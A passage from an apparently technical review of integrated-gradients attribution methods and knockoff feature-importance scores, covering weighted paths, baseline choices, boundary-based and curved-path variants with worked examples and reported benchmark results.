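A small change to integrated gradients produces the declining weights of Swap Integral. The analyst computes attributions for baselines spread evenly along the path, instead of only for the far end, and averages them. Suppose one feature moves and the output falls by d at position λ. A baseline before λ gives an attribution of zero, and a baseline beyond it gives d. Positions run from 0 to 1, so a share 1 − λ of the baselines lie beyond the fall, and the average attribution is d × (1 − λ). A fall of 0.9 at λ = 0.1 then scores 0.81, and the same fall at λ = 0.9 scores 0.09.

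If the baselines extend to Λ, the weight is 1 − λ/Λ, which is the weight in Swap Integral, Λ − λ, divided by Λ. Swap Integral is therefore the same calculation, up to the constant factor Λ, applied to accuracy instead of the model's output. With Λ = 10, nine tenths of the baselines lie beyond the replacement.

Kamalov and colleagues prove the general result for several features moving together. Their variable α runs from the baseline to the input, so it equals 1 − λ. For baselines drawn from any density p on the path, they show that the average attribution is

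(x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ G(α) × [slope of F with respect to feature i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where G(α) is the probability that the sampled baseline lies at or before α. The reason is that a baseline at position s covers only the path from s to the input. The slope at α therefore enters the average only for baselines with s at or below α. For uniform sampling G(α) = α, which is 1 − λ, as in the derivation for one feature.

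Kamalov and colleagues also show that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled baselines. If only one feature moves, this is the area under the curve of output drops up to λ = 1. The same sum can be checked with two moving features, using the product x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). Ordinary integrated gradients gives each feature 3, while uniformly sampled baselines give each 2. The output along the path is 6α², which averages 2, so the attributions should sum to 6 − 2 = 4, and they do. The method therefore does not satisfy ordinary completeness, which would require them to sum to 6, the full change in output.

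### Does the declining weight reduce noise?

Kamalov and colleagues present the weighting as a way to reduce noise in gradients. If independent noise of equal strength affects the gradient at every point of the path, weighting by α reduces the variance of an attribution to one third. They tested this on a linear, a quadratic and an S-shaped function of three variables, with artificial noise and 1,000 trials each. The weighted variance was between 0.334 and 0.339 times the unweighted variance.

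The weights shrink the attributions as well as the variance, so a smaller variance is not always an improvement. If the slope is constant along the path, as in the linear function, the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. For the product x1·x2, the slopes grow in proportion to α, so the attribution falls only from 3 to 2 and the relative noise falls by about 13%. The declining weight therefore helps when the largest slopes lie near the input, and hurts when the useful slopes are spread evenly or lie near the baseline. The simulations confirm the variance formula, but they do not show where the useful gradients of a trained network lie.

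### Other ways to weight the path

The weight can also follow curves other than a straight-line decline. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) multiplies the slope at each point by any non-negative function g(α) before integrating. A constant g = 1 gives ordinary integrated gradients. Kamalov and colleagues show that sampling baselines along the path can produce any g that rises from 0 to 1 without falling. For example, drawing more baselines near the input makes the weight decline faster as λ increases.

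An analyst could similarly change the weights in Swap Integral. The score could be the integral of e^(−λ) × D(λ) over all λ above zero, rather than up to a limit, so that a permanent crossing at λ has weight e^(−λ). The four rows would score 0.61 for the crossing at 0.5, 0.27 for the one at 1.3, 0.15 for the short excursion and 0.05 for the crossing at 3. About 63% of the total weight on D would lie before λ = 1, compared with 10% at a limit of 10. The false discovery rate guarantee would still hold, because every column would have the same weights. Whether power would improve needs testing, and weights that decline quickly would discard much of the signal for the two clouds.

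Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight the path by steepness instead of position. They multiply each slope by the rate at which the output changes along the path:

IDG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ [slope of F with respect to feature i] × [rate of change of F along the path] dα

The aim is to remove contributions from saturated stretches of the path. If only one feature moves, the product of the two factors is the square of the output's rate of change. An output that rises evenly by h over a share w of the path then contributes h²/w, wherever the rise occurs. A rise of 1 scores 10 over a tenth of the path and 100 over a hundredth, and the score grows without limit as the rise approaches a sudden jump. Two classifiers with the same boundary can therefore produce very different scores if the output of one changes more abruptly there.

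Walker and colleagues write that their method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, including completeness, when the output never falls along the path. But completeness can fail even with a single feature. For F = x/2, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 0.5, but the attribution is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Doubling the output would also quadruple the attribution, so the method does not satisfy linearity either. These failures matter more to an analyst who wants to interpret the size of an attribution than to one who only wants to rank pixels within one image.

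Rankings are what the experiments of Walker and colleagues tested. They used 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and three image networks. In the insertion test, they added pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the network's score for the correct class rose. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in the same order and recorded how quickly it fell. Their method had the best result in all twelve combinations of test and network. For the network ResNet101, these were the scores:

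| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left-IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Left-IG, an earlier method, stops integrating once the output reaches 90% of its final value. This cutoff is a hard limit like Λ, except that it discards the part of the path closest to the input.

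The weights explain only part of the improvement, because Walker and colleagues also placed more sample points where the output changes fastest. In a separate comparison, the weights raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546 with evenly spaced points, and changing the spacing raised it further to 0.586. The tests also rely on partly blurred or blackened images, so they have the weakness that led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms to experiments.

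The results still conflict with the idea that changes near the input generally deserve more weight. In one example from Walker and colleagues, the network's score for the class rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from a black image, and their method places 31 of its 50 sample points there. In another, they judge that the gradients at α = 0.02 alone give an excellent explanation. Uniform baseline sampling would multiply those gradients by 0.02 and nearly remove them. Kamalov and colleagues describe the gradients near the baseline as a source of noise, but unlike Walker and colleagues, they did not compare their weights on trained networks.

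The best weights therefore depend on where along the path the model's behaviour is informative. A photograph may become recognisable while it is still very dark, so the decisive change can occur close to a black baseline. A knockoff path has realistic feature values at both λ = 0 and λ = 1, and moves away from the data as λ increases beyond 1. This is a reason to give less weight to λ well above 1, but not much reason to prefer λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.9.

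Some methods instead divide each step's change in output differently among the features. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family in which the features' shares at every step add up to 1. In integrated gradients the shares are roughly proportional to the slopes, and in a variant called Important Direction Gradient Integration, to the squared slopes. No part of the path counts for more than another, so the attributions still add up to the total change in output. For a model with only one feature, the result again depends only on the endpoints.

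### Squared error in a linear model

For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares and scored by squared error on its training rows, integration selects the same features as Swap. The loss rises as D(λ) = λ² × D(1) for every column, so the limit of integration doesn't affect the selection. A feature and its knockoff have steps of equal length in opposite directions, so the sign of W depends only on their coefficients β and β′. Under Swap, W is (β² − β′²) × (mean of (r − x)²). The matching selections agree with experiments by Thanasutives and colleagues, in which the two scores had identical error rates and power for a sparse linear model.

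With squared error, early changes do not count for more in total. The weight Λ − λ still declines, but the slope of D, 2λ × D(1), increases. The product of the weight and the slope is largest at λ = Λ/2. With Λ = 10, the changes around λ = 5 contribute most, and the area between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is only a thousandth of the total.

Accuracy behaves differently because a misclassified row counts as only one error, however far it moves past the boundary. This is why the limit changed the relative scores of the linear classifier's two coefficients, and why the integral could reverse the order of two of the four rows.

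The equivalence for squared error also fails when the model's errors are correlated with the steps, as can happen on held-out rows or with a penalised regression. If e is the error for a row and s = r − x is its step, moving the feature turns the error into e − λβs. The loss then rises by λ²a − 2λb, where a is β² × (mean of s²) and b is β × (mean of e × s). The Swap score is a − 2b, while the area divided by Λ³/3 is a − 3b/Λ, or a − 0.3b at a limit of 10. Integration therefore reduces the effect of this correlation and brings the ranking closer to one based on a alone. An analyst can compute a from the coefficient and the two columns, without running the model along the path.

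## Choosing the direction and length of the step

How early a row crosses a boundary depends on both the classifier and the step r − x. For a single numeric feature, the only choices are the step's sign and length.

Suppose the prediction changes where the feature equals b, with all other features held fixed. The row gets there when x + λ(r − x) = b, so it crosses the boundary at

λ = (b − x) / (r − x)

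if this number is positive. That happens when the boundary and the replacement lie on the same side of x. If the number is negative, or if r equals x, the row never crosses, however large the integration limit.

### One row and three replacements

For example, a classifier might predict 1 when the feature lies between −1 and 4, and 0 elsewhere. If a row with label 1 has the value 3, the prediction starts out correct.

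| Replacement | Step | Boundary on that side | Distance to it | Crossing at λ = | Score at λ = 1 | Area up to Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |

The score varies with the replacement even when the row, the classifier and the feature stay the same. The replacements 1 and 5 give steps of equal length in opposite directions, while 3.5 and 5 move the row toward the same boundary by steps of different lengths. The replacements 1 and 3.5 give the same score, although the boundary in the direction of 1 is four times as far away as the one in the direction of 3.5. A replacement of 3.1 would bring the row to the boundary only at λ = 10, giving a score of zero.

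A high score can therefore mean that the classifier depends heavily on the feature, or that the replacements happened to lie far away on the convenient side. Averaging over many rows evens out luck in individual draws, but not a difference between columns. If one column has steps c times as long as another and the two are otherwise alike, then

area with the longer steps, up to Λ = (1/c) × (area with the shorter steps, up to cΛ)

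The length of the step and the integration limit are one choice. The analyst sets a single Λ for the whole table, but the typical step differs between columns, so how far the path reaches differs too. Changing a feature's units does not matter, because it multiplies b − x and r − x by the same factor.

### Why paired steps are fair

Swap Integral moves a feature from x toward its knockoff x̃, and the knockoff from x̃ toward x. The two steps, x̃ − x and x − x̃, have equal lengths and opposite signs. If a feature's steps are unusually long, so are its knockoff's, and the length inflates both scores.

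The signs balance only on average. Suppose a classifier predicts A when the feature and its knockoff sum to less than 6, and a row of class A has the values 2 and 3. Moving the feature raises the sum, and the row reaches the boundary at λ = 1. Moving the knockoff lowers the sum, so the row never reaches it. If the path ends at Λ = 10, the feature scores 9 in this row and the knockoff scores 0, although the classifier treats them identically. For a null feature, a row with the values 3 and 2 is equally likely and gives the reverse scores. These differences average out over many rows, but they add noise to W.

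Permutation Integral is fair in a weaker sense, because only the distributions of the two columns' steps match. It shuffles the columns separately, so in any one row the steps can differ in length as well as in sign.

None of this makes different features comparable. The selection rule ranks W values across the whole table, and a relevant feature with short steps can rank below a null feature with long ones. An analyst could remove this effect by giving every column steps of one standard deviation, computed from the feature and its knockoff together, and by moving each row both up and down. The false discovery rate guarantee would still hold, because swapping a feature with its knockoff does not change their joint standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 1, the row at 3 would cross at λ = 1 going up and λ = 4 going down, for an average score of 7.5 whatever its replacement. However,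 the row would no longer pass through a realistic replacement value at λ = 1. Gimenez and colleagues did not test such a version.

### Knockoffs that stay too close

For a normally distributed feature with variance 1, the standard deviation of the knockoff step is the square root of twice the feature's entry in the matrix D. The table shows the results for a row that starts one unit from a boundary and takes a step of one standard deviation toward it.

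| Entry in D | Correlation of feature and knockoff | Typical step | Crossing at λ = | Area up to Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 9.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 8.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never | 0 |

A knockoff identical to its feature gives no steps and so no discoveries. A near copy is almost as bad, for two reasons. First, the steps are tiny and the crossings come late, and late crossings count for less. Second, the classifier cannot easily distinguish the two columns and may use either, which pushes W toward zero under any importance score.

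Gimenez and colleagues describe a sampler for models with hidden variables that can keep the original value where a distribution is too complicated to sample from. The result is still a valid knockoff. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, the analyst could keep the hidden states inferred from the data and redraw only the observed values. This makes sampling easier, but Gimenez and colleagues expect such knockoffs to stay closer to the originals and to have less power.

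The standard recipe for Gaussian knockoffs favors longer steps by making the correlation between features and knockoffs as small as possible. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (Spector and Janson, 2020), the paper that introduced knockpy, shows that this can backfire badly. In the earlier example of two features correlated at 0.9, the recipe gave feature 1 and its knockoff the same sum as feature 2 and its knockoff in every row. One row had features 1.0 and 1.4 and knockoffs 1.5 and 1.1, so both pairs sum to 2.5. If the label depends on feature 1 minus feature 2, which is −0.4 in this row, then knockoff 2 minus knockoff 1 is also −0.4, and the two differences match in every other row too. A classifier that uses only the knockoffs therefore predicts exactly as well as one that uses only the features, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

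Spector and Janson prove that this can remove almost all power. Their theorem covers normally distributed features that all have the same pairwise correlation, of at least 0.5, and a label that depends on a weighted sum of the features plus noise. As the numbers of rows and features grow, with the number of rows growing more slowly than the square of the number of features, power at a target FDR of 10% or less tends to zero. This holds for any score that treats all features alike, so integrating along a path would not help.

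Their remedy is to choose D so that the other features and all the knockoffs together reveal as little as possible about each feature. In the example with two features, one version of this criterion lowers the entries in D from 0.2 to about 0.12, which shortens the typical step from 0.63 to 0.48. In a wide range of simulations with correlated features, the new knockoffs often had far more power than the standard ones, and never much less. A shorter step is evidently worth accepting if it lets the classifier tell features from knockoffs.

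### Do knockoffs point in a better direction?

Gimenez and colleagues also attribute Swap Integral's advantage over Permutation Integral to the direction of the steps. They argue that a row "stays longer" in the data when it moves toward its knockoff than toward a shuffled value.

For a single feature, if a knockoff and a shuffled value lie on the same side of x, both paths pass through the same points. A row at 2 reaches 4 at λ = 2 if the knockoff is 3, and at λ = 0.5 if the shuffled value is 6. The row stays in the data longer with the knockoff only because it moves more slowly.

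Knockoffs and shuffling give steps with systematically different signs when the data form clusters. Consider the two clouds around (1, 1) and (5, 5), and a row in the lower cloud whose first feature is 2. Its knockoff is a fresh draw from the lower cloud, and 84% of such draws are below 2, so the row usually moves back toward the centre of its own cloud. A shuffled value is below 2 only 42% of the time, because half of the values come from the upper cloud. Shuffling therefore moves this row toward the boundary between the clouds more often than the knockoff does, and with longer steps. However, the row's second feature stays near 1, which is unrealistic when the new first value comes from the upper cloud.

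Gimenez and colleagues inferred the role of direction by comparing the two methods as wholes, without varying direction alone. Replacing shuffled values with knockoffs changes the signs of the steps, their lengths and the way the steps of a feature and its knockoff are paired, and any of these could account for the gain in power. A simple check would be to shorten the shuffled steps until they match the knockoff steps on average. In the example with two clouds, the root mean square step is 3.16 for shuffled values and 1.41 for knockoffs, so this means lowering the limit of Permutation Integral from 10 to about 4.5. If that closed the gap in power, length would explain it; otherwise, the signs or the pairing would be more likely explanations.

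### Walking the path backwards

Swapping the two ends of the path in integrated gradients (IG) changes the sign of every attribution but not its size. In the IG formula, which *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) restates, the swap reverses the difference between input and baseline and leaves the average slope unchanged.

A swap integral behaves differently. In the earlier example, the classifier predicts 1 between −1 and 4, and the row has value 3 and label 1. The replacement is now 8.

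| | From 3 toward 8 | From 8 toward 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the start | correct | wrong |
| Where the prediction is correct | up to λ = 0.2 | between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.8 |
| Area up to Λ = 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Area up to Λ = 10 | 9.8 | −1 |
| IG, if the probability of class 1 is 0.9 at 3 and 0.1 at 8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The IG row takes the start of each path as the baseline. Up to Λ = 1, the two areas always differ by D(1), the Swap score of the forward path, because each measures accuracy relative to its own starting point. Beyond λ = 1 they are unrelated, because one path runs up to 53 and the other down to −42. An analyst who wants to know which boundaries lie near the real data therefore has to start from the real value, because a path that starts from the replacement would cross the boundary nearest the real value late.

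### What a fixed baseline cannot see

When many features move at once, the direction is the list of differences between the input and the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines how every feature moves. A feature that already has its baseline value does not move, so black pixels always score zero when the baseline is an all-black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients does not highlight the black parts of the animal. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a medical model with a baseline of zero for blood sugar. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be in mortal danger, but the feature would receive an attribution of zero.

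The blind spot fades as a pixel's value moves away from the baseline. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the average slopes are equal, a white pixel receives ten times the attribution of a dark grey pixel with value 0.1 when the baseline is black. When the baseline is white, the white pixel receives none. The scores therefore mix brightness with importance, just as the score for a single column mixes step length with importance.

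Sturmfels and colleagues compare several ways around this:

| Baseline | How the analyst makes it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | set each pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its value | still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred | blur the image heavily | pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change |
| Uniform noise | draw each pixel at random | some pixels land close to their original value by chance |
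| Average over training images | use expected gradients, with real images as baselines | converges more slowly |

They ran a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, removing the highest-scoring pixels first. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores. They conclude that no baseline is clearly best, and that each one reflects an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

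Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues that the analyst should first decide what question the explanation is meant to answer. A baseline of average feature values explains how a prediction differs from the one for an average input, and averaging over all training rows explains how it differs from the prediction for a randomly drawn row. Hentschel asks why the prediction differs from a neutral one, which is the prediction a model would make knowing nothing about the case. If 5% of companies go bankrupt, the neutral prediction is 5%. Many different inputs produce that prediction, so Hentschel averages IG over real rows, giving the most weight to those with predictions closest to neutral. Each row supplies its own direction, and a feature is missed only if its value in every row matches its value in the input. A single artificial input with a neutral prediction would be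 simpler, but both it and the path from it could lie in a region without data.

### Starting from a nearby decision boundary

The direction can also be based on the classifier's decision boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the boundary that separates the input from other classes. Their boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) uses the closest point where the predicted class changes as its baseline, then computes IG along the straight line from there to the input. *MFABA* (2023), which proposes a later boundary-based method, describes BIG as one of the first such methods.

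For example, suppose the score for class A is the linear function 6 − x1 − x2, so the boundary is the diagonal where the features sum to 6. We want to explain the row (1, 2), which has a score of 3.

| Baseline | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| (1, 1), centre of its own cloud | 0 | −1 |
| (5, 5), centre of the other cloud | 4 | 3 |
| (2.5, 3.5), nearest boundary point | 1.5 | 1.5 |

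The classifier treats the two features identically, but the first three baselines give them unequal attributions, and they don't even agree on which feature matters more. From the nearest boundary point the attributions are equal, because the shortest way to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it. For any linear score F with coefficients w that is zero on the boundary, this gives

BIG(i) = F(x) × w(i)² / (sum of the squared coefficients)

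The square appears because the coefficient enters twice, once as the slope and once as the step. As a result, a coefficient ten times as large gets a hundred times the attribution. Also, no attribution can be negative while F(x) is positive, so the analyst can no longer tell from the sign whether a higher or a lower value favours the class.

The attributions also depend on the features' units, because the units affect which boundary point is nearest. If the analyst records x1 in units half as large, its values double, its coefficient halves, and the attributions change from 1.5 and 1.5 to 0.6 and 2.4. Pixels share a common unit, but ages and financial ratios do not, so tabular features need to be put on a common scale first. Wang and colleagues state that BIG satisfies all the axioms that IG does. Completeness does hold, but IG satisfies linearity and invariance to units with a fixed baseline,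 and BIG's baseline moves whenever the model or the units change.

Wang and colleagues tested BIG on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which a box marks the labelled object. For a standard ResNet50 network and for one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, they measured:

| Measure (higher is better) | Standard: IG | Standard: BIG | Resistant: IG | Resistant: BIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
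| Overlap of positive pixels with the box | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of positive attribution inside the box | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Positive share of all attribution within the box | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The largest gain, in the last row, is the least informative. For a linear classifier, BIG produces no negative attributions, so it would score a perfect 1 there wherever the box was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain may come from the choice of baseline. The first two rows are better evidence that BIG finds the object, but their gains are modest. Some of the boxes also miss relevant objects, and others include a lot of background.

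With BIG, the analyst doesn't have to choose between black and white baselines. In a photograph of a black dog and a white dog, IG left it unclear whether the network had used the white dog to predict "Labrador retriever". BIG attributed the prediction to the black dog, and a follow-up experiment supported this.

The main difficulty is finding the boundary. Locating the exact nearest point is NP-hard for networks of this type, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. Wang and colleagues ran several search algorithms and kept the closest point any of them found. For the standard ImageNet network, the search found a change of class for only 72.1% of the images. For the rest, it returned its last attempt, so the path did not start on a boundary. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the search succeeded for 98.7%, but the distance it found depended on how thorough it was. A single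 algorithm put the boundary at an average distance of 0.41, and adding a second reduced this to 0.12.

These boundaries are also very close to the photograph. The average distance for the standard ImageNet network was 0.55, measured over all pixel values together on a scale from 0 to 1. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, that is a typical change of about a third of one grey level out of 255. The baseline looks identical to the photograph, and the whole path stays close to it. But a boundary this close may not separate images that a person would put in different classes. For the resistant network, whose boundaries lie farther away, IG and BIG gave nearly the same attributions, with an average distance of 0.69 between them, compared with 17.07 for the standard network. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who can train a resistant model can use ordinary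 IG and skip the search.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also require the boundary point to lie within the data. Their search starts at a real row and moves toward randomly chosen rows of whichever class currently has the lower predicted probability, in smaller and smaller steps, until both classes have a probability of 0.5. The analyst finds many such points and picks the one closest to the input. The paper warns against distant boundary points because the path may cross other parts of the boundary. The attributions would still add up correctly, but they would mix the slopes of boundaries that run in different directions.

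Their experiments used only synthetic data, with two features, three features, or simulated brain images. Nearby boundary points gave only positive attributions and distant ones gave mixed signs, which they present as a sign of reliability. This is weak evidence that the attributions are accurate, because the squared coefficients already make positive values likely. Morasso and colleagues suggest recovering the lost information by reporting the step and the average slope separately. If a patient's hippocampus is smaller than in the baseline and a smaller hippocampus raises the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease, the step and the slope are both negative and their product is positive. A reader can tell from the separate factors, but not from the product, that the volume is low and that low volume raises the predicted probability.

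Boundary-based methods and Hentschel's proposal also use different neutral points. If a model predicts a 20% bankruptcy risk for a company, a path from the boundary at 50% explains why the model rates the company as relatively safe, while a path from the 5% average explains why it rates the company as risky.

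## Bending the path to stay near real data

A path between two real data points can pass through points that don't resemble real data. The midpoint of a straight line between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and if the data form two clusters around (1, 1) and (5, 5), the midpoint between them lies in an empty region. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up a network's gradients along the whole path, including at these unrealistic points. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) point out that a straight line changes every pixel at the same relative rate, as if pixels were independent, though in real images they depend on one another.

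Researchers have proposed many curved paths, with two aims. Some paths keep the intermediate inputs realistic, so that the gradients come from regions where the network had training examples. Others avoid inputs where the output changes steeply, assuming that steep gradients are mostly noise. These aims can conflict, because a classifier is usually steepest at its decision boundary, and the most informative part of that boundary separates real rows of different classes.

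### Manifold IG

Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), the output is F = x1·x2, and the path runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The straight line passes inside the circle, where there are no data, and gives attributions of −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. The quarter circle between the same points gives −0.79 and 0.79. The attributions sum to zero on both paths because the output is zero at both ends, but their size depends on whether the path follows the data.

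Following a circle is easy because one number, the angle, describes each point. Images have no such known coordinates, so Zaher and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to find some. This generative model has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Manifold IG then takes three steps:

1. Encode the baseline and the input.
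2. Place a series of codes between them, and adjust the codes until the decoded images change as little as possible along the way.
3. Add up the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

The second step minimises

½ ∫ (speed at which the decoded image changes)² dt

and the solution is the shortest path through the images that the decoder can produce, travelled at constant speed. In one example, a dog's nose appears first and the surrounding features follow. The classifier's confidence rises gradually on this path, whereas on the straight line from a black image it jumps early and then stays flat.

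Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flowers. They measured how much the attributions change when the image changes slightly (sensitivity), and how badly the attributions predict the effect of perturbing the image (infidelity). Lower is better for both:

| Method | Pets: sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
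|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Another experiment altered images so that IG's attribution map would resemble the map of an unrelated picture. Manifold IG's maps changed much less. But the attack targeted IG's straight path, so it reveals little about how well Manifold IG would withstand an attack designed against it.

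The main objection is that the generative model's errors enter the explanation. The path ends at the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, not at the photograph. If a classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction 0.6, the attributions account for the 0.6 and leave the remaining 0.3 unexplained. An autoencoder that smooths away fur texture will also produce a path with little texture in it, so texture will receive little credit even if the classifier relies on it.

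Zaher and colleagues reduced this mismatch by training their classifiers on reconstructions. Their results therefore come from classifiers adapted to the generative model, and an analyst who has to explain an existing classifier may not be able to retrain it. The autoencoder also could not reproduce the plain black image used as the baseline, so they added black and white images to its training data, which in effect extended the data manifold to include the baseline.

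### Guided IG

Guided IG changes the order in which features move. At each step it computes the gradient and moves the features with the smallest slopes toward their final values, leaving the most sensitive features until later.

Take F = x1·x2 again, with the baseline (1, 0) and the input (2, 3). At the baseline the slope is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so Guided IG moves x1 first. The output stays at zero during this move, so x2 then receives all 6 units of the change. IG gives 1.5 to x1 and 4.5 to x2. Guided IG gives x1 nothing, although moving x1 from 1 to 2 doubles the final output.

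The path needs no generative model, but nothing keeps it near real data. Zaher and colleagues warn that it can stray far enough from the straight line to enter regions associated with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* adds that avoiding large gradients discards informative ones along with the noise.

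### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard also want to avoid steep gradients, but they define the path as a shortest route, or geodesic. The length of a path is the total rise and fall of the output along it:

length = ∫ |rate of change of F along the path| dt

If the output rises directly from 0.1 to 0.9, the path's length is 0.8. If the output first dips to 0, the length is 1. Any path on which the output never reverses direction therefore has the minimum length, however steeply the output changes. The straight line is often such a path, so the definition of length alone gives no reason to bend it.

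Salek and Enguehard argue that geodesics prevent attributions from cancelling. Their no-cancellation axiom requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. Since the signed values must also add up to the change, no two attributions can have opposite signs. They state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic.

The linear function F = x1 − x2/2 is a counterexample to the theorem. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), including the straight line, which is a geodesic here, gives attributions of 1 and −0.5. Their absolute values add up to 1.5, but the output changes by only 0.5. The negative attribution is correct, because raising x2 lowers the output.

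In practice the method depends on two approximations, which do penalise steepness. For small problems, Salek and Enguehard scatter points through the input space, link each to its nearest neighbours, and give each link a cost equal to its length times the average size of the gradient on it. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the cheapest route from baseline to input. For images, they start from a straight line and shift its points to minimise

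sum over points of (distance from the original position) + β × (size of the gradient)

where β sets how strongly the path avoids steep regions. Their printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would attract the path to steep regions, so the plus sign here follows their description instead.

They tested the first approximation on 10,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with a network that predicts which crescent a point belongs to. They ranked the points by total absolute attribution and recorded what share of the top half the network assigned to the upper crescent. Averaged over noise levels, the share was 89% for Geodesic IG, 81% for IG and 60% for Guided IG, compared with 50% for random scores. Blanking out features, a simpler method, reached 87%. The measure somewhat favours Geodesic IG, because attributions that cancel each other raise a point's absolute total, and Geodesic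 IG aims to prevent such cancellation.

For real images, they used 100 photographs from Pascal VOC and a ConvNext network. They masked the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted probability fell, averaging over different amounts of masking. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and Guided IG 0.20, where higher is better. The gain over IG is sizeable, but they report no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG is also much slower, taking about 14 minutes per image, compared with five seconds for Guided IG and one second for IG.

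### How a detour can miss the boundary that matters

If the output differs between the two ends of a path, the path must cross the boundary somewhere. Penalising steep gradients can change where it crosses.

Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 across the diagonal where x1 + x2 = 6. The rise is steep between the data clouds around (1, 1) and (5, 5), and gentle in the empty lower right corner. The straight path from (1, 1) to (5, 5) crosses the diagonal at (3, 3), and each feature receives 0.5. A path that avoids steep gradients could first raise x1 to 7 while x2 stays at 1, then raise x2 to 5, then bring x1 back to 5. If the output completes its rise during the first move, x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 0.

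Both sets of attributions add up to 1, but the first reflects the part of the boundary that separates the two clouds, while the second reflects how the classifier extrapolates into a corner without data. Penalising steepness does not inherently favour the first. Keeping the path near the data would rule out the detour, although it would not make the gradients at (3, 3) reliable if few training rows lie there.

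The approximation for images can also lower its penalty by moving points apart at the boundary, so that none lies on the steepest part of the path. The numerical sum may then miss much of the change in output. Walker and colleagues' integrated decision gradients instead gives that part the most weight.

### IG² and adversarial paths

Zhuo and Ge build a path that deliberately seeks out the model's sensitive directions. Their method, IG², starts at the input and picks a reference image from another class. At each step it changes the image in whichever direction most quickly reduces

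(distance between the network's internal activations for the current image and for the reference)²

The activations come from the layer just before the output. The last image reached becomes the baseline, and the method adds up the gradients of the original class score along the path. Each contribution is the product of two slopes, one for the class score and one for the distance to the reference, so a pixel scores highly only if it affects both.

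For a linear model with its score as the internal activation, the path runs parallel to the coefficients, so the attributions are proportional to the squared coefficients, as in boundary-based IG. For a photograph of a Doberman, the input and the final image differed mostly on the dog's body, whereas using a black baseline resulted in little attribution to the dark fur.

Adversarial gradient integration also follows gradients toward another class, but it builds its path from adversarial examples. IG² at least moves its path toward the internal activations of a real image. Neither method requires the intermediate images to be realistic, and a network's activations can approach those of a cat while the image still looks like a dog.

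IG² computes two gradients per step, one to extend the path and one to score it, so it takes about twice as much computation as IG with the same number of steps. It also has to extend the path one step at a time, whereas IG can evaluate all its points in parallel.

### Spectral IG

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, bring in the broad structure of an image before its details. They treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix of pixel values, one matrix for each colour. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simple patterns, ordered by a number σ that measures their size. The largest pattern starts to appear at the beginning of the path, and a smaller one starts at

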